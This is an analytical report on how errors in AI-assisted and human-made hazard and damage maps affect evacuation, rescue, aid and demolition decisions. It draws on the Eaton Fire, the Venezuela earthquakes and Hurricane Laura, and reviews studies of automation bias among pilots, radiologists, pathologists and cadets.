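The reviews disagree about whether anyone asked for an earlier evacuation. The consulting firm McChrystal Group interviewed fire department staff who recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that orders should cover the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada. Its account, published by Los Angeles County, adds that staff at the command post did not remember the suggestion. Citygate Associates examined a six-minute phone call between two officers at 11:24 p.m. and the text messages that followed. The texts named two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire, and Citygate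 could find no support for McChrystal Group's account. The texts are good evidence of what most concerned the two officers, but they don't record everything said in the call or rule out a separate conversation.

The fire department had asked for the Citygate review of its own decisions, which is a reason to compare the findings with others. *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026) reports that a Fire Safety Research Institute investigation, which the governor had commissioned, affirmed that city and county agencies had failed in planning, communication and response. By 1 December 2026, the state auditor had reached similar conclusions (Stone, 2026). California's attorney general is also investigating whether discrimination by race, age or disability delayed the alerts (Newsday, 2026), though Citygate Associates found no sign of this.

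The commanders extended the orders when they had evidence that the fire was moving west. Under the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 2%, they should have extended them unless they were at least 98% sure that the fire would stay away. Citygate Associates gives no probability for any hour of that night, so we can't use the rule to work out exactly when the order was due. Under the rule, though, a lack of reports from the west was a weak reason to wait, because the commanders had no view of the mountainside and so couldn't expect such reports even if the fire was moving that way.

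In January 2025, the county sometimes warned every zone next to one under an evacuation order, but it had no policy of doing so. Warnings under such a policy would have depended less on seeing the fire. If the county had applied one at 9 p.m., the zones just across Lake Avenue would have received a warning more than six hours before their evacuation order. Zones further west would still have needed a separate decision. An agent could apply this rule reliably because it would need only the zone map and the list of current orders.

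*County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) reports that since the fire, the department has begun using FireGuard and testing another satellite service that can detect fires started by embers. The department also supports assigning a specialist to follow the available information during difficult fires without also having to command crews.

Better images will not fix every cause of late alerts. The McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found several weaknesses rather than a single point of failure, including contradictory rules about who decides on evacuations. If nobody is sure who may order an evacuation, the alert could be late even when an agent's map reaches the command post on time. The county's emergency management office had 37 budgeted positions, and Nicchitta's *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*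 (2025) proposed expanding it over three years, starting in 2026.

### How people respond to mistaken alerts

An evacuation order only helps if people follow it. The McChrystal review of the Eaton Fire found that social media posts with the words "The fire is moving east" made some residents west of Lake Avenue less willing to leave. The posts were broadly true early in the evening. A screenshot of an agent's map could mislead people in the same way if it circulates for hours without a timestamp.

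*Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a meteorologically inaccurate graphic that a county emergency manager in Alabama published after Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. The manager had asked a chatbot to show where dangerous winds might threaten the coast. Most emergency agencies don't permit their staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably widespread anyway. The account doesn't establish whether anyone made a worse decision because of the graphic.

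In 2025, researchers described a planned experiment to test whether people would trust an alert less if they knew that AI had made it. Each of 420 participants from a densely populated, disaster-prone community would see a mock social media post about an approaching hurricane, from either an AI or a human source. Half the posts would give a wrong shelter address and route. The researchers would then ask participants how credible the post was and whether they would follow it, share it or help others.

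The researchers expected people to find AI alerts less credible and to lose more trust after an AI mistake than after a human one. Their abstract gives no results, so the experiment isn't yet evidence for either claim. Local people could easily recognise the planned mistake. An error they couldn't recognise would be more dangerous, because they might act on it without losing any trust.

*The Influence of Information Source and Modality on Flood Risk Perception* (Dinesh, Dabiri and Behzadan, 2025) found that the source of a flood map had little effect. The experiment randomly assigned 796 people in the United States to see flood maps from one of three organisations, plain satellite views or photographs of real floods. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they said they were to take precautions, although photographs made the flood risk seem more severe than most of the maps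 did.

This is weak evidence that people ignore the source of a map. Even the plain satellite views, which showed no flood risk, made no significant difference to people's intended precautions, so the survey may not have been able to detect such effects. The participants were mostly young men recruited online, and none of them had to decide whether to leave home. None of the maps was presented as AI-made.

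Officials often fear that false alarms will make people ignore later orders. After the county-wide alert, elected leaders and emergency managers broadly agreed that it had made later alerts less credible, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. This was their judgement rather than a measurement, though they may well be right. The effect would be hard to test in Los Angeles because nearly everyone received the alert, leaving no similar group for comparison. Researchers would need to compare how many people left when ordered in places with different histories of false alarms.

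The cost-loss rule can at least show how large the effect would have to be. Take 20 evacuations of a zone with a 5% risk. On average, 19 are needless and one is timely. Together they cost 20C, and the timely one avoids a loss of 50C if everyone leaves. If only a share q of the residents still obey by then, it avoids 50C × q. The orders remain worthwhile as long as

50C × q > 20C, or q > 0.4.

Never ordering an evacuation at this level of risk would therefore be better only if false alarms drove compliance below 40%. The true break-even point is probably lower, because people who stay home avoid the burden of leaving. But the calculation leaves out any effect of false alarms on how people respond to other orders. If needless evacuations in low-risk zones made people slower to leave when the risk was 50%, the harm could be much greater.

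The county-wide alert also differed from the false alarms in the calculation. Those are needless evacuations, in which the danger was real but did not reach the zone, and officials can explain afterwards why they acted. Most of the people who received the Kenneth Fire alert, however, were never at risk from that fire. To avoid this second kind of false alarm, officials should check that an agent's alert goes to the right area and names the place and time. Raising the agent's risk threshold would only produce more misses.

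## How map errors affect rescue, aid and damage decisions

A damage map stays in use much longer than an evacuation alert, which does most of its good or harm within a few hours. Search teams may use the map on the first night, aid agencies in the following week and engineers a month later. Each may receive it in a different form, so an error can get worse after publication even if the original file is unchanged.

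### How an error grows after publication

People often drop a map's caveats when they summarise it. For the coast of La Guaira, Microsoft's HASTE flagged 8,400 buildings as damaged and marked 3,000 as unknown because of cloud. An analyst might pass on both numbers with a note that nobody has checked them on site. After three more summaries, a minister could read only that 8,400 buildings were damaged, without the note or the number of unknowns.

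Reports sometimes repeat a damage estimate but change the area it covers. The Free Press Journal reported the radar estimate of about 58,870 damaged or destroyed buildings as a nationwide figure. DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* (2026), an article by a commercial hazard-tracking service, gives what is almost certainly the same estimate, about 59,000, for the central La Guaira coast alone. Both descriptions could be right only if nearly all the damage was on that coast. HASTE covered about 72,000 buildings there, so about four in five of them would have to be damaged, but HASTE flagged only 12%. An aid planner who relied on the coastal figure could send far too much aid to La Guaira and too little elsewhere.

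A total can also mislead when it is quoted without saying what it covers. GFDRR, the World Bank's disaster-risk facility, published an estimate for the Venezuela earthquakes that covers direct damage to buildings and infrastructure but not further economic losses or recovery needs. Anyone who quotes it as the full cost of the earthquakes will understate that cost.

Adding up individual buildings creates a different problem. If a model misses 50 damaged buildings in a district and wrongly marks 50 sound ones, the district total is still correct. But the two kinds of error seldom balance. The image model in the Caracas example, which finds 90% of damaged buildings and wrongly marks 2% of sound ones, would give these totals in two other districts:

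| | Large district | Small district |
|---|---|---|
| All buildings | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Damaged buildings | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Damaged buildings marked | 900 | 1,800 |
| Sound buildings marked | 1,980 | 160 |
| Total on the map | 2,880 | 1,960 |

The small district has twice as many damaged buildings, but the map ranks the large one first. A coordinator who divides tents by these totals would send about 60% of them to the large district, which has a third of the damaged buildings.

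An analyst who knows the model's error rates can correct the totals. If m is the share of buildings that the map marks, r the recall and f the share of sound buildings that the model wrongly marks, then

estimated share damaged = (m − f) ÷ (r − f).

For the large district, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is correct. But when most buildings are sound, a small error in f changes the result a lot. If the analyst assumed that the model marked 2% of sound buildings and it actually marked 2.5%, the corrected total would be 56% too high.

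When agencies share a map, its errors can affect more decisions. Ya Libnan, summarising a report by Microsoft, writes that OCHA distributed the HASTE analysis through its humanitarian network in Venezuela. This helped organisations work from the same information, but it also passed on any mistakes in the analysis. If Microsoft later corrected the map, an agency that had saved the earlier version would have to notice the correction and replace its copy. Several agencies' maps may also agree only because they all include the same layer.

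Early decisions can affect which evidence people collect later. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 damaged buildings, but the first map marks 600 in District A and 300 in District B, where more of the damage is under intact roofs. A coordinator divides nine assessment teams in proportion to the marked buildings, sending six to District A and three to District B. Each team finds 20 more damaged buildings a day, so the count rises by 120 a day in District A and 60 in District B.

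| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked on the first map | 600 | 300 |
| Teams sent | 6 | 3 |
| Additional damaged buildings found in three days | 360 | 180 |
| Known damaged buildings after three days | 960 | 480 |

After three days, A still has twice as many known damaged buildings as B, and the gap has grown from 300 to 480. The new reports are accurate, but they appear to confirm the first map because the coordinator sent twice as many people to look in A. Anyone who compared finds per team could see the problem, since the rate is the same in both districts. In practice, teams in B might find more each, because more damage there remains undiscovered. That would gradually correct the picture, provided somebody made the comparison.

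Something similar may have happened in Venezuela, although there is no evidence that it did harm. UNDP reports that in early July it and the government launched drone missions over the priority areas its RAPIDA assessment had identified. Starting with the places that seemed worst hit made sense, but if RAPIDA had underestimated the damage somewhere, that place would also have been less likely to get the sharper images that could show the mistake.

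### An experiment with crisis practitioners

*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment, held in The Hague in January 2020, that tested whether experienced people stop such errors once they notice them. The experiment used no AI and had 24 participants: eleven experienced analysts, ten experienced decision-makers and three students. Several of the analysts came from organisations that make disaster maps, including HOT and MapAction.

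The participants worked in three groups, each responsible for one country in a fictional epidemic modelled on the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. They had to decide which districts should get treatment centres. The researchers used altered data from the real outbreak and deliberately left gaps in each analyst's files.

In each country, one district had many more infections than the others, but the researchers split its records so that each analyst's file covered only one month. In one country, this district, Niprusxem, had 5, 20, 125 and 160 cases in four successive months, a total of 310. The next most affected district had 240, so even the analyst who saw 160 cases in Niprusxem would not have ranked it first. The group could get the correct total only by merging its files.

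The data on treatment capacity had another gap. Only one analyst in each group had a table showing the number of beds at each health facility. The others had the same table with the bed column empty.

In the first stage, the analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps, tables and graphs. All three groups noticed that their infection data differed, and one warned the other two, but none noticed the gap in the capacity data. Real data from the Ebola outbreak lacked detailed capacity figures for 58% of entries, so an empty column may have looked normal to people who had worked with such data.

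Even so, all three groups presented infection figures based on only one member's file. Some analysts suggested merging the data, but another response to the discrepancy was for one analyst to upload an incomplete file to a shared folder, which the rest of the group then used. The discrepancy disappeared because everyone now had the same incomplete data.

Paulus and colleagues attribute this mainly to time pressure. According to the observers' notes, the groups discussed recommendations more and corrected data less as the deadline approached. With about 20 minutes left, one analyst called the data quality questionable but said it was too late for further analysis. The researchers also suggest that participants wanted to start work in their preferred software and to avoid conflict within the group. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group with more time,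 so it can't show how much the deadline mattered.

In the second stage, the decision-makers joined their groups and had 60 minutes to place a limited number of treatment centres, each with ten beds. Early on, one decision-maker asked why some areas of the map were empty, and another asked whether the data was trustworthy. An analyst replied that cases might be under-reported and that group members had received different datasets. Nobody then insisted on merging the files, and the analysts who held the missing records didn't offer them. One decision-maker argued that "indecision kills". All three groups placed their centres using the incomplete figures.

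The third stage tested whether participants would look for evidence against their decision. Each person saw one-sentence summaries of ten new datasets about the district their group had prioritized, five supporting the choice and five opposing it. Participants could request as many datasets as they liked, but the survey included a reminder that their reading time was limited. On average, they requested 2.94 supporting and 1.82 opposing datasets. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011), although the analysis included only 17 people.

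Paulus and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek information that supports an existing belief. The result is weaker evidence that people would stick to a wrong decision, because participants never received the datasets they requested and could not move the treatment centres. Some may also have had practical reasons for their choices. For example, someone who had just sent beds to a district might want to know if many health workers there were infected, even without wanting to defend the decision.

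All three groups in the first two stages failed, but three groups are too few to give a reliable failure rate for real operations. The participants also worked with tables of infections rather than satellite images. Still, they had the skills to make the correction, and the files they needed were in the same room.

An AI agent with access to all such files could merge them in seconds, which would remove much of the time pressure on the analysts. But the decision-makers used the data even though they had already heard it was unreliable. A warning on an agent's map may have just as little effect if it comes without advice on what to do differently.

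### Revised figures in Venezuela

UNDP's debris estimate rose from 1.2 million to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July. UNDP had warned in every report that field inspections still had to validate the estimate. The increase was large enough to change a clearance plan, because disposal sites sized for the first estimate would have had no room for the other 900,000 tonnes, or 43% of the total.

The original estimate would also have made progress look much better than it was. DisasterAWARE reports that crews had removed about 792,000 tonnes in La Guaira by September, which the government described as about 37% of the 2.1 million tonnes. The same amount would have been 66% of the original estimate.

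It is not known which decisions officials based on the estimate of 1.2 million tonnes. UNDP says RAPIDA's results helped the government choose priority municipalities, deploy engineering teams and plan for demolition waste, but it doesn't say which version of the debris estimate went into each decision. The plan for clearing debris now uses the higher figure. UNDP's article of 13 August still describes clearance as a future operation, so the correction probably came before most of the heavy work. The error may also have had less effect on the ranking of municipalities, because a higher total changes the ranking only if the estimates for some areas rise more than others. UNDP gives no breakdown that would show whether they did.

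In the other revision, the US Geological Survey (USGS) moved the epicentre of the larger earthquake from inland, near Yumare and Morón, to about 20 kilometres west of Catia La Mar, on the La Guaira coast. DisasterAWARE had published an analysis on 30 June that tried to explain why so many people had died 180 kilometres from the epicentre, mainly by pointing to soft coastal soil. The new location invalidated the analysis's central claim, because the deadliest area had been close to the earthquake.

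On 25 September, 18 days after USGS issued a shaking map for the new location, DisasterAWARE rewrote the article and listed its errors at the top. One was the interval between the two earthquakes, which was 32 seconds rather than 39. The rewritten article gives more weight to the position of the fault, the direction it broke and the weakness of the buildings, and now describes soft soil as only a likely contributor.

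Even USGS had not applied the correction to all its results by late September. Its fatality model, last run on 13 July, still used the inland location and gave a probability of about 81% that more than 10,000 people had died. The official count in August was 6,509. USGS had also not recalculated how many people experienced each level of shaking. An agent that combined the new epicentre with those older results would have been using two different locations for the same earthquake.

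It is not known whether anyone sent teams or money to the wrong place because of the early location. Reports of collapsed buildings on the coast would have limited that risk. But UNDP's first national damage estimate, US$6.7 billion, may have relied on the inland location, because RAPIDA uses models of shaking and UNDP published the estimate only two days after the earthquakes. UNDP doesn't say in its account which shaking model it used or whether it repeated the calculation.

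### Search teams and aid deliveries

Rescuers can't wait for corrections like those UNDP and USGS made. Residents and relatives did much of the first rescue work in Venezuela, digging by hand before organised teams arrived, so no damage map could have misdirected that work. By 29 June, more than 40 international teams were working there.

A damage map can help rescue teams choose a neighbourhood, but it is a poor list of places to dig. Forty teams spending 20 minutes per building, including travel, would need 70 hours of continuous work just to look at all 8,400 buildings that HASTE flagged on the coast. An image from above also can't show whether anyone is alive under the rubble, so rescuers still need to hear from neighbours or use dogs and listening equipment.

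False alarms waste those teams' time. A team has to visit 1.3 buildings on average to find a damaged one if 75% of the marked buildings are damaged, but 3.2 if only 31% are. Misses can matter for longer than the first few days. Eight days after the earthquakes, Chilean firefighters reached a security guard, Hernán Gil, who was still alive under a collapsed shopping mall. If a coordinator had decided where to stop searching by using a map that didn't mark that building as damaged, the error could have been fatal a week after the map appeared.

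Aid agencies usually make decisions about neighbourhoods rather than single buildings. In the clearest reported example from Venezuela, Catholic Relief Services, a US aid organisation, and its local partner, Caritas Venezuela, used HASTE's maps to decide where to send help first.

This is evidence that aid workers acted on an image model's output, but not that the maps improved the distribution of aid. Ya Libnan, which relays the supplier's account, does not list the areas chosen or those that had to wait, so nobody can compare the choices with later inspections. The reported use fits Microsoft's guidance that the outputs are preliminary and need human validation. An agency looking for the worst-hit neighbourhoods can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the errors are spread fairly evenly. It would do worse if the model missed most of the damage in one kind of building, or if someone counted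 the 3,000 buildings under cloud as intact.

Microsoft reported that HASTE maps informed decisions within an hour of an earthquake in Colombia in August 2026. At that speed, responders would have had little time to compare the maps with reports from the ground. An aid agency can still change its next delivery when those reports arrive.

### Demolitions after Hurricane Laura

Map errors can cancel out across a neighbourhood, but not in decisions about single houses, where one household bears the whole error. If a map overstates the damage on one street and understates it on the next, the neighbourhood may still receive about the right number of tents. But if such errors lead officials to demolish a repairable house and leave a ruined one standing, both households are harmed.

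After Hurricane Laura struck south-western Louisiana in August 2020, agencies in Lake Charles used drone images instead of inspecting the damage on the ground. People labelled the damage without any image model or AI agent, and some of their labels were wrong. These errors led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired, at great cost to residents and the agencies.

Manzini and colleagues cite *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), a study by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, for this account. The study's discussion of lessons learned supports part of it. Local officials said they intended to stop using virtual inspections of homes and buildings because inaccurate remote inspections in 2020 and 2021 had caused delays and extra costs. That passage doesn't mention drones or demolitions, so those details rest on the account by Manzini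 and colleagues, which doesn't say how many houses were wrongly demolished.

The National Academies study gives an estimate of 10,000 demolished homes in Louisiana to describe the damage from Laura, not to count mistaken demolitions. Hurricane Delta struck the same area six weeks later and further damaged buildings that Laura had weakened, so it would be hard to establish now which houses were still repairable when officials decided whether to demolish them.

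Because COVID-19 limited personal contact, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) moved both damage assessments and help with applications online or to other remote channels. The National Academies report that, as a result, some Louisiana residents missed out on money they were eligible for. The study doesn't separate the effect of poor damage assessments from that of less help with the forms. In Alabama, where property owners submitted their own photographs, a FEMA representative and some others the study committee heard from disagreed about whether the change had helped or hindered claims.

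Drone images can still be useful for less drastic decisions. After Laura, the US Army Corps of Engineers could use them to help decide which homes qualified for temporary roof coverings, according to *Blue roof recipients witness USACE innovation* (2020), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. If a drone operator missed a hole in a roof, the owner could ask somebody to look again. A mistaken approval would waste some plastic sheeting and a crew's time.

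In Venezuela, UNDP's drone surveys can assign a damage category to every building. UNDP says the imagery supports field evaluations of which apartments are safe, which need repair and which must be demolished. These evaluations are an important safeguard against wrong labels. By 24 August, inspectors had rated 11,001 homes as high-risk. If officials decided to demolish that many homes based on labels alone, and 5% of the labels were wrong, about 550 households could lose homes that should have been left standing.

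### How easily people can reverse each decision

A map error that is a nuisance in one decision can have permanent consequences in another. The table gives a rough comparison, and the times will vary between disasters.

| Decision | How soon someone can reverse it | What the reversal costs | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a search team to a street | Within minutes, by radio | Another journey | Time lost for people trapped elsewhere |
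| Choosing where to deliver aid | At the next delivery, often days later | More transport and supplies | Days without shelter, food or medicine |
| Planning debris removal | Within weeks | New sites, trucks and contracts | Time and money already spent |
| Refusing a temporary roof | After another inspection | An inspector's visit and the covering | Belongings that rain has ruined |
| Demolishing a house | Only before work starts | One inspection before, a new house after | The original home |

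A commander can redirect a search team sent to the wrong building in a minute, but people trapped under another building may have died in the meantime. Waiting for a perfect map would not help them either, so for rescue it makes more sense to act on an uncertain map and change course as soon as reports from the street contradict it.

Aid decisions are easier to correct, although a household may struggle to obtain a reversal that the agency could easily make. The National Academies describe older storm survivors in Alabama and Louisiana who could not complete online forms without the personal help they would normally have received. Such survivors might be unable to file even a simple appeal against a wrong damage label, so an agency that counted only successful appeals would underestimate its errors.

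Demolition calls for the opposite approach to rescue. The cost-loss reasoning that can justify an evacuation at a 5% risk does not justify tearing down a house that is probably beyond repair, because an inspector can usually check it first. Suppose a visit costs $300 and wrongly demolishing a repairable house causes a loss of $100,000. The visit is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong label is greater than

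$300 ÷ $100,000 = 0.3%.

Few damage maps come close to that accuracy for individual buildings. In a comparison by Manzini and colleagues, annotators using drone and satellite images disagreed about at least 29% of the buildings. A damaged building may endanger people while its owner waits for an inspector, but officials can fence it off to keep residents out, then remove the fence if the damage label turns out to be wrong.

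## Automation bias in people who use AI maps

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what it leaves out, instead of checking for oneself. It threatens the most common safeguard for an agent's map, which is a person who reviews the map before anyone acts on it. A wrong damage label leads to a demolition only if somebody accepts it, and that person can often check other evidence, such as a photograph of the house or a neighbour's report.

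### What counts as automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from research on airline pilots. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for two kinds of error that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of searching carefully for information.

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, a team leader sends rescuers to a street that an agent's map marks as destroyed, although a photograph in the team's message group shows the houses standing. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. This happens when a coordinator sends no helicopter to a cut-off hospital because an agent's list leaves it out, although a police report on the coordinator's desk describes the collapsed bridge on its only access road.

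In both examples, the person could have found the contrary evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if someone trained for the job could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. If checking a map would take an hour and the decision is due in five minutes, following the map may be a mistake but it isn't automation bias, and training can't help a coordinator who has neither the time nor the data to check.

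Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A team leader who never opens the photograph shows the weak form. A leader who studies it and still decides the agent must be right shows the strong form, and reminding that leader to look at the photograph would not help.

Complacency, one of several responses to automation that are easy to confuse with this bias, means monitoring a system less closely. An officer might compare the first ten map updates with field reports, find no errors and stop comparing. The officer has become complacent even if the eleventh update is correct. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

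Anchoring is the pull of a first figure on a later estimate. Suppose an analyst working alone would have put the number of damaged buildings in a district at 1,200, but sees the agent's figure of 2,000 and settles on 1,600. Researchers measure the pull as

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate),

which here is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the analyst ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means that the analyst adopted its figure. Moving halfway towards a second, independent estimate is often sensible. But the agent's figure deserves less weight if both relied on the same satellite image and could share an error.

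People can make errors with AI maps even when their trust is reasonable. For example, a coordinator who follows a flood map that turns out to be wrong isn't showing automation bias if the tool had proved accurate in the same valley and no report contradicted the map.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. A coordinator who received a false flood warning last week might ignore a correct one today. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

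### The cockpit experiments

In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, Mosier's team gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although other instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots who used it shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

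In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested both forms of the bias on 80 students. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

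Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aid raised the average score over all 100 events from about 84 to 89. An emergency office that judged an agent only by average results could therefore see an improvement and overlook the new errors.

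Too much trust in the aid doesn't fully explain these errors. The students estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka interprets this correlation as evidence that the students who trusted the aid most made the fewest errors, but the measure counted how often students thought the aid had failed.

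### Wrong advice to professionals

More recent experiments have tested people on tasks closer to their own work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

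| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade less often than the others, but still more than half the time. These differences overstate the harm, because the middle column includes any help from correct suggestions. A comparison with radiologists working alone would show the harm more clearly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

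Kahn and colleagues studied people more like emergency commanders. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

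In the easier trials, the picture contained enough information to answer the question. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

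The gap doesn't prove that military training reduces automation bias. In practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, which is close to guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it can't show whether cadets would notice something the AI had left out.

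The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high because, judging by the total number of trials, it seems to include those in which the person's first answer already matched the advice.

An agent's map usually comes with text written by a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access seem to have made too little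 use of good advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in ordinary medical practice, where a chatbot prepared material before patients saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, but notes written with and without its help were almost impossible to tell apart. This is some evidence that doctors don't automatically accept a chatbot's assessments outside the laboratory. However, the notes might have looked alike because the chatbot's assessments were mostly what the doctors would have written anyway. Neither trial planted errors in the model's advice, so neither can show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

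### What a time limit changes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how time pressure affected 28 pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a task similar to estimating what share of a district's buildings are damaged. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real image model, which was very accurate on only about half of the images. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

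| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments reversed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversals, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average weight of the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

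A judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. Wrong advice reversed a correct judgment in about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. The countdown made these errors larger but not more frequent, although 19 cases in each group are too few to rule out a modest difference in frequency. Some reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI, because people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many.

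The countdown increased the weight of the AI's estimate only slightly, and had far less effect than seeing the estimate at all. Suppose an analyst working alone would say that 20% of a district's buildings are damaged, and an agent reports 60%. The analyst's final estimate would be about 39% without the countdown (a weight of 0.48) and about 42% with it (a weight of 0.54).

The participants were more accurate with AI and a 10-second limit than alone with no time limit. But at the 25% threshold, correct AI advice fixed only 29 wrong judgments, while wrong advice made 38 correct judgments wrong. The AI could improve the average estimate and still worsen judgments at the threshold, because a small change near 25% can reverse a decision even though a large improvement far from 25% may not affect one. An agent that improves damage estimates on average could also worsen some decisions about which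 districts qualify for aid.

Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

### Disaster managers and readers of AI-made maps

*Decision-making in disaster operations*, by Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes, reports on tabletop exercises in which participants played disaster managers. They made assignment decisions, first without help and later with advice and explanations from a computer system. As the decisions grew more complex, the participants tended to rely more on intuition. They accepted the system's recommendations as good enough and found deciding easier with them. This shows that people in such a role may welcome automated advice, but accepting sound advice isn't a bias. To measure automation bias, an exercise has to include wrong recommendations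 and count how many the participants catch.

The closest experiment with maps made by AI agents tested members of the public. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that redraws official Japanese data on floods and landslides as clearer maps for residents. Twenty-four people aged 21 to 31 used one of these maps and one municipal map to find shelters, compare risks and plan evacuation routes. They scored 0.75 out of 1 and took about 20 minutes with the agents' maps, compared with 0.66 and 27 minutes with the municipal ones.

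The experiment used the same official data as the municipalities, with no planted errors. Participants were planning for a future disaster, without an emergency deadline. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can make a map easier to use, but not whether people would notice a wrong one. Clear design could make errors harder to catch, because a wrong map with boldly marked shelters and little clutter is just as easy to follow as a correct one. Some participants worried that the agents might have left out important details.

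No known experiment has given emergency managers or image analysts faulty maps from an AI agent, though one may exist. Claims about automation bias among responders therefore rest on evidence from other people and other tasks.

### The argument from cockpits and clinics to operations centres

The argument that responders will rely too much on AI maps has four premises:

1. People rely too much on automated advice in the tasks that researchers have studied.
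2. Responders are similar to the people in those studies.
3. Reading an AI-made map is similar to those tasks.
4. Time pressure makes people rely more on automation.

The evidence for over-reliance in the tasks studied is strong, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Wrong suggestions misled most of the radiologists, while wrong advice reversed only about 7% of the pathologists' judgments. Much of the literature may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the others used paid online workers, who have an incentive to finish quickly and had no stake in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. However, the mammogram and pathology experiments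 found the bias even in specialists looking at familiar kinds of image, so expertise seems to reduce the bias but not remove it.

Responders may be less like these specialists than they seem. A coordinator who uses an agent because no mapping expert is available may be excellent at running a rescue but have little practice judging damage from satellite images, and so may resemble the inexperienced radiologists more than the experienced ones. An image analyst in a mapping agency would be more like the pathologists.

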